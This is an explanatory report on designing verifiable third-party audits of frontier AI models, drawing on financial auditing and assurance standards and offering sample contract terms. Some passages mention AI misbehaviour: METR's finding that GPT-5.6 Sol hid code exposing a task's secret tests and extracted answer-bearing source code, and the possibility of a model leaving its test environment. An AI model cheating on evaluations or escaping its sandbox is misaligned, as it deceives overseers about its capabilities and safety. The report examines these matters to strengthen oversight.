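| State Comptroller | Official powers and the city's own reviews | Likely breaches the city had missed | Whether each one was an actual breach |
| Analysts of the EU audits | Public reports without the confidential parts | Auditors treating similar cases differently | Whether auditors had done the tests they described |
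| PCAOB inspectors | The audit files and the legal power to read them | Opinions without enough evidence behind them | In most cases, whether the accounts were wrong |

Only the PCAOB's inspectors routinely trace an auditor's conclusion back to the evidence. They can do so because auditors must keep a file that an outsider could follow and must hand it over on request. Public data is weaker evidence, but Gerchick and colleagues didn't need anyone's permission to use it, and no board could remove their findings before publication.

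The case for keeping audit files also applies to frontier models, and may be stronger there. A company's invoices still exist years later, whereas a developer may withdraw a model a few months after an audit. An inspector who had the transcripts and grading notes could still check the audit's conclusion. The Illinois Act's limits on copying and note-taking would make such a check harder.

Deficiency rates, which are used to assess financial audits, would be a poor measure of frontier AI audits because there may be so few to inspect. The PCAOB inspected 312 audits at the six largest firms in 2025. If a frontier AI regulator had six audits a year to inspect, and found two deficient one year and one the next, the change would not show that audits had improved. The regulator could inspect all six instead of a sample, and readers would learn more from its reasons for finding an audit deficient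 than from the rate.

Clear criteria may be the hardest thing for frontier AI audits to copy. Accountants have detailed rules, and New York has a formula, though a crude one. Auditing frontier developers is more like auditing whether large platforms have met their duty to reduce systemic risk, because nobody has settled how much reduction is enough. Albert found that most platform auditors checked procedure instead, such as whether the platform had documented its risks and linked each to a remedy. Auditors of frontier developers would probably do the same if a law required them to judge whether catastrophic risk was "adequately" controlled but didn't define the term.

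The European regime will soon provide a direct test. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026), and the deadline for meeting the extra duties is the end of December (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). Most services designated in 2024 published their first audits in 2025, so ChatGPT's could appear in 2027. It would cover the DSA's concerns, such as illegal content and the protection of minors, but not models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

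## What should the terms of a checkable audit contain?

PCAOB inspectors can retrace a financial audit because the auditor had to keep a file from the start. Most AI reviews have no such requirement, so the evaluator and the developer have to write an equivalent one into their contract. They can borrow from several published standards, though each covers only part of what a second reviewer needs.

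### The standards on offer

#### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor of a frontier developer had to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor works from | What the auditor can conclude | Is it possible yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely information the company supplies | How a particular system behaves | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
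| 2 | More non-public information and fewer unchecked statements | What risks the company as a whole poses | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions again, across all relevant systems and processes | The same, with more confidence | No |
| 4 | Evidence strong enough to expose deception | Also that the company didn't deceive the auditor in any way that matters | No |

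A developer could give the auditor a more cautious model than the one it sells, and a Level 1 auditor might then report on the wrong model in good faith. A Level 4 auditor should be able to rule out this substitution, but nobody can yet carry out a Level 4 audit.

The levels describe the auditor's confidence, which readers can't always share. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be reproducible wherever feasible, but they would let companies publish a summary or redacted version while boards and some regulators see the full report. A reader of a Level 4 audit could therefore have excellent reasons to trust the auditor but be unable to recalculate any of the results. They also propose that each finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one stops being true, which would help every reader, whatever the audit's level.

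#### The evaluators' standard and the developers' report

In December 2025 a group of evaluators launched the AI Evaluator Forum and published a standard, AEF-1. The speakers listed in Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* came from METR, AVERI, RAND and other organisations that test models. METR (2025), whose staff contributed to AEF-1, says it covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations.

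*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the minimum conditions of AEF-1. Evaluators must be able to send the model any input they choose and, ideally, inspect its internals. They need enough computing power to explore as well as run fixed tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must control the scope, methods and presentation of the results, and be open about their methods. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), AEF-1 also bars people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family hold shares in it.

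Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has access. They looked at three joint tests by the international network of government institutes. In one, a 2025 test of agents led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. An institute in that position gets credit for its tasks but may depend on others to repeat the test.

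A 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes three possible jobs for outside assessors: confirming a developer's own work, testing its claims by different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that it lacks.

The Forum suggests concentrating "replication testing", called a rerun here, on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. It accepts that reruns can expose coding errors, biased scoring and results that depend on tiny changes to a prompt. But it doesn't require them, because they take time and computing power and may depend on information the developer can't safely share. Its report describes what member companies do or have considered doing, and isn't binding on them.

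Evaluators and developers disagree most about who controls the audit. The Forum describes developers engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to be informative, which leaves the developer to decide both timing and depth. Under AEF-1, the evaluator controls the scope and methods, and Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to set their own criteria.

#### Standards from outside frontier AI

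ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, meaning a company's policies and procedures for handling AI. A certificate from such a body can show that a developer has a procedure for testing its models, but not that any model passed a test.

The current edition of ISO/IEC 17025, from 2017, requires testing laboratories to keep technical records that would allow someone to repeat a test under conditions as close as possible to the original. Laboratories also owe their clients confidentiality, so outsiders may have no right to see those records. Kalkar and colleagues add that an evaluator can apply a method properly even though the method doesn't support the claim. For example, a laboratory could have run τ-Bench Airline without error even though some of the benchmark's tasks were faulty.

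Accountants use ISAE 3000 for assurance on subjects other than past financial statements. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains that the standard separates four roles: being responsible for the system, measuring it, commissioning the work and giving the opinion as practitioner. The company under review may fill more than one of these roles, including commissioning the work. The practitioner must keep a file that an experienced outsider could follow, much like a financial auditor's. But ISAE 3000 contains no criteria for judging whether an AI system is safe or fair. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, wants the standard to be used but says in the paper's subtitle that "What We Need is the Right Content".

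NIST, the US standards agency, has so far aimed for something more general. Its *Outline* (2025) proposed a framework for AI testing that defines a test as a specified, repeatable procedure but prescribes no particular methods, because NIST thought the field was changing too fast. NIST took comments until 12 September 2025 and planned to write a full draft and submit it to the US committee that sends proposals to ISO and IEC. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum asked for an appendix with separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI.

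| Standard | Status | Most useful for | Must another party be able to repeat the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels | Researchers' proposal | Stating how much the auditor took on trust | Only where feasible |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary, first version | Independence and access | Not among its main conditions, though open methods help |
| Frontier Model Forum report | Description of industry practice | Choosing which results to rerun | No |
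| ISO/IEC 42006 | Published 2025 | The competence of certification bodies | No, since it concerns audits of procedures |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | 2017 edition | Laboratory records | The records must allow it, but outsiders have no right to them |
| ISAE 3000 | In use | Roles and audit files | Another practitioner must be able to follow the work, not repeat it |
| NIST outline | Early stage of a draft | Shared definitions | A test must be repeatable in principle |

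All of these would have the reviewer follow a stated method, and most address the reviewer's independence in some way. They differ more on publication. AEF-1 lets the evaluator decide how to present the results, while a laboratory working to ISO/IEC 17025 may report to its client alone. ISO/IEC 17025 comes closest to requiring repeatable work, but even with good records, a second reviewer can't repeat the work if the developer has withdrawn the model. The contract therefore has to secure the records, the right to see them and continued access to the model.

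### Terms for one engagement

Suppose an outside evaluator agrees to test whether a model called Tern 3 can repair software. The model and the numbers below are invented. The annexes would hold the technical details.

| Term | What the parties agree | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Without human help, Tern 3 repairs more than half of reported bugs in open-source Python projects that would take a professional one to four hours | The developer advertises that the model "can do software engineering" |
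| Version | Build 3.1.7, with the harness and settings in Annex A. The evaluator sends the same 20 prompts on the first and last days and compares the answers | Buyers credit the result to a later build, or the developer changes the model during the test |
| Exclusions | The test doesn't cover other programming languages, the security of the repairs or the model's safety. The evaluator drops an attempt only if equipment fails for reasons unrelated to the model, and lists every case | Readers take silence as good news, or awkward failures disappear |
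| Access | Queries to that build, with its written reasoning, for 20 working days at 100 attempts a day. The build stays available to the second reviewer for 12 months | The evaluator runs out of time, or nobody can rerun the test |
| Budget | 100 tasks, six attempts at each, and up to 50 million tokens per attempt | The evaluator mistakes a shortage of tokens for a lack of ability |
| Stopping rule | The evaluator makes all 600 attempts before calculating a score. If the model leaves the test environment or the build changes, the evaluator stops and reports an incomplete test | Someone stops as soon as the score looks good, or keeps going after a dangerous fault |
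| Tolerance for a repeat | The parties fix the method for calculating it in advance, with one range for the same tasks and a wider one for new tasks | Each side picks a range that suits it after seeing both scores |
| Retained records | The evaluator publishes hashes of the tasks and scoring code before the test, and keeps them for seven years with all transcripts, dropped attempts and notes of judgement calls | The evidence disappears, or someone changes the scoring afterwards |
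| Redaction | The developer has ten working days to request removal of personal data, security details or trade secrets of the kinds listed in Annex B. The evaluator marks each gap and states whether the conclusion depends on it. Nobody may remove the score or these terms | The developer cuts bad news as a trade secret |
| Second reviewer | Annex C names a reviewer who has no ties to either side, and whose fee the parties set aside at the start | The only people able to check the result have a reason not to |
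| Publication date | The evaluator announces the test before it starts and publishes the report 30 working days after the last attempt, whatever the result | The developer buries an unfavourable review |
| Correction | Anyone may report an error. The evaluator answers within 20 working days and publishes corrections beside the original text | A known mistake stays in circulation, or vanishes without explanation |
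| Money and interests | The fee doesn't depend on the result. Nobody who owns shares in the developer works on the test, and the evaluator sells the developer no advice | The evaluator has a financial reason to be kind |

#### Agreeing what the result will mean

The claim has a threshold of one half, so the parties also have to agree what to do with a score close to it. If Tern 3 scores 60% and its results vary as much as those in the earlier rerun example, the 95% range is about 51% to 69%, and the evaluator can report that the evidence supports the claim. A score of 55% would give a range of about 46% to 64%, which includes values on both sides of the threshold, so the contract should allow the evaluator to conclude that the test didn't settle the question. Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding because otherwise a company could benefit from withholding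 information.

The parties can agree on the formula for the tolerance and apply it to the first evaluator's task-by-task results. They can't write a fixed figure into the contract, because the right range depends on how consistently Tern 3 performs across attempts.

The terms also need a rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheats. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed a task's secret tests. In another task, the model extracted source code containing the expected answer. The Tern 3 contract could count such attempts as failures and require the evaluator to also publish the score under the other ways of counting them.

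Some problems appear only after testing starts. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record their plan in advance, document and justify later changes, and report planned tests separately from exploratory ones. If the evaluator notices halfway through that Tern 3 fails whenever a project uses a database, they can investigate and report it, but they can't quietly replace the original claim with one about projects without a database.

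#### Writing down what METR had only informally

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the redaction term has to be in writing. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex as the harness. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

OpenAI and METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. METR reports that it changed no conclusions or important wording as a result of this check. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The Tern 3 term would make the informal understanding an obligation, which would add little burden for a developer that already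 intended to follow it.

The parties may still disagree about whether a passage contains a trade secret. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an independent arbitrator make the final decision in disputes over access, and that a company objecting to a request be required to propose an alternative. The same procedure would work for redactions. If a developer objects to a transcript that reveals an unreleased feature, it could offer a version that describes the step in general terms, and the arbitrator could decide whether readers can still follow the finding.

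Control of the records matters as much as control of the report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists rules for storing, deleting and escrowing evaluators' notes among the terms an agreement could contain, and warns that too much control by the developer could make an assessment less independent or credible. In escrow, a neutral party holds the records and releases them under agreed conditions. This would suit a developer that doesn't want its transcripts kept on the evaluator's computers for seven years, but the terms should prevent the developer from blocking the second reviewer's access to them.

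#### What the second reviewer does

The second reviewer of Tern 3 would recalculate the score from the records, read the transcripts of 20 random attempts, and rerun 20 random tasks six times each. If enough depended on the result, they would also test the model on 100 new tasks. They would publish a short statement under their own name that includes any disagreement.

Someone has to pay for repeat work, and both original parties may lose interest once they have a result they like. Kalkar and colleagues therefore suggest a protected reserve for repeat work, which neither the funders nor the first evaluator could veto. They imagine it as part of a compulsory industry fund, but two parties could do the same on a small scale by depositing the second reviewer's fee with a third party before testing begins. Several of them work for evaluation organisations, which would gain from more paid reviewing,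 but that is a weak argument against a reserve.

### Objections

Developers and evaluators could both complain about the cost. At the price AISI has reported, the 600 original attempts would cost about $6,000 and the second reviewer's 120 about $1,200. New tasks would probably cost far more. If a software engineer paid $100 an hour needs ten hours to write and check each one, 100 would cost $100,000. Checking the first evaluator's work on the original tasks is therefore much cheaper than finding out whether the result holds for others. France's evaluation institute, in advice summarised by AISI, recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out which results matter to a decision. A buyer comparing coding assistants, for example, could probably do without the 100 new tasks.

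The Tern 3 schedule also puts ten weeks between the first day of access and the report if the evaluator uses all 20 days. A developer could release the model in the meantime, unless the release depends on the result, in which case the developer has to wait for the report. The parties could shorten the wait by agreeing on the tasks and the harness while the developer is still training the model.

#### Secrets

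A Google-supported paper from RUSI, a British defence research institute, matches kinds of outside access to kinds of security risk and recommends that the industry agree on common access tiers (RUSI, 2026). This is better than treating all access as equally dangerous. The Tern 3 evaluator never handles the model's weights, so a burglary at the evaluator's office couldn't expose them. The transcripts are more sensitive, because a competitor could train its own model on Tern 3's written reasoning. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists ordinary precautions for such material, including company-managed devices, activity logs and limits on copying.

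The evaluator's tasks also need protection, since a later build may have been trained on them. The AILuminate benchmark has reserve sets of prompts so that its makers can rotate them, according to MINT Research. The Tern 3 evaluator could hold back some tasks for the next build.

Deeper access carries larger risks, so a reviewer who needs the weights to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability may have to work on the developer's premises, without taking copies away. This protects the model but makes the review harder to check, unless a second reviewer can also work there.

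#### Standards before the science is ready

A bad standard could lock in methods that stop working a year later, and several official bodies have been cautious. NIST has refused to prescribe methods, and participants in a discussion reported by AISI left open how flexible templates for evaluation reports should be. In June, the European Commission was still asking experts what independence and qualifications outside evaluators of the most advanced general-purpose models should have (*Call for participants*, 2026).

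But most of the Tern 3 terms don't fix a method. In next year's contract, the evaluator could replace the harness, the scoring or all the tasks, and would still have to keep the transcripts, mark the redactions and publish on time. The tolerance depends more on the method, because its formula assumes that a success rate is a sensible measure. METR's three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show that a familiar measure can fail badly when a model cheats. If the contract had required a single number, METR would have had to choose among them. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators disclose when no reliable method exists for a question, which is more useful than a precise answer from an unreliable method.

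Standards bodies could also test whether their standards work. A NIST report sketches a way to evaluate whether an AI standard meets goals such as reducing harm and earning public trust. A fair test of terms like these would be to give second reviewers the files from reviews done with and without the terms, and count how many findings the reviewers could confirm in each set.

#### Audits as reputation cover

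A company may want an audit mainly for publicity. Kalkar and colleagues note that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take a package of securities from one rating agency to another until one gave it a top rating. Investors relied on ratings that didn't reflect the risk. AI developers that choose among evaluators could likewise keep switching until they got a favorable result, and publishing the audit's terms wouldn't stop them.

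A public list of reviews would reveal any that went unpublished. Kalkar and colleagues also want every evaluation to produce a fixed public statement of its limits and overall result, and the contract could require the developer to link to that statement whenever it mentions the review. The evaluator also needs the right to contradict the developer publicly. Such terms would have made it harder for HireVue to write its 2021 announcement.

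These measures can't help when the claim being tested is too easy to meet. A developer could commission an honest, fully documented and repeatable test of whether its model can fix spelling mistakes in computer code. Readers would have everything they need to check the report, but they would still have to notice that it doesn't tell them much.

### Which terms every review needs

The division below is a judgement, and none of the standards divides the terms in the same way. The middle column lists terms that cost little or that nobody can supply after the review has ended, and the right column lists those that cost more or require more from the developer.

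| Subject | Every review | High-stakes reviews as well |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Claim, version, exclusions, budget and stopping rule | An outside check that the claim answers the question people care about |
| Access | A stated allowance of time and queries | The tested version kept available, and access to internals if the claim is that an ability is absent |
| Records | Transcripts, scoring code, dropped attempts and judgement calls | Published hashes, and a copy in escrow |
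| Repeating the work | Detailed results and a tolerance fixed in advance | A second reviewer, a rerun and newly built tests |
| Publication | A public listing, a fixed date, marked redactions and a way to correct errors | An arbitrator for disputed redactions |
| Money | Disclosure of who paid and of any conflicts of interest | A reviewer whom someone other than the developer selects and pays |

A review that involves no test, such as one of whether a company followed its own safety policy, would not need the budget or the tolerance, but the rest of the middle column would still apply. A small evaluator could meet most of it with a shared folder, a dated plan and a web page.

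A review is high-stakes if someone will rely on it for a decision that could cause severe harm or be hard to reverse. That depends on the use as much as on the model. Kalkar and colleagues note that a company might use one model both to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and that only the screening may warrant an independent evaluation. The Tern 3 test could likewise be high-stakes or not, depending on who uses the result. If a software company uses it to choose a coding assistant, the middle column is enough, because a mistake would cost the company some money and mean changing supplier. If a government uses it to decide whether Tern 3 could take over most of its developer's research, it should also require the right-hand column, and the claim being tested should be about research rather than bugs in Python.
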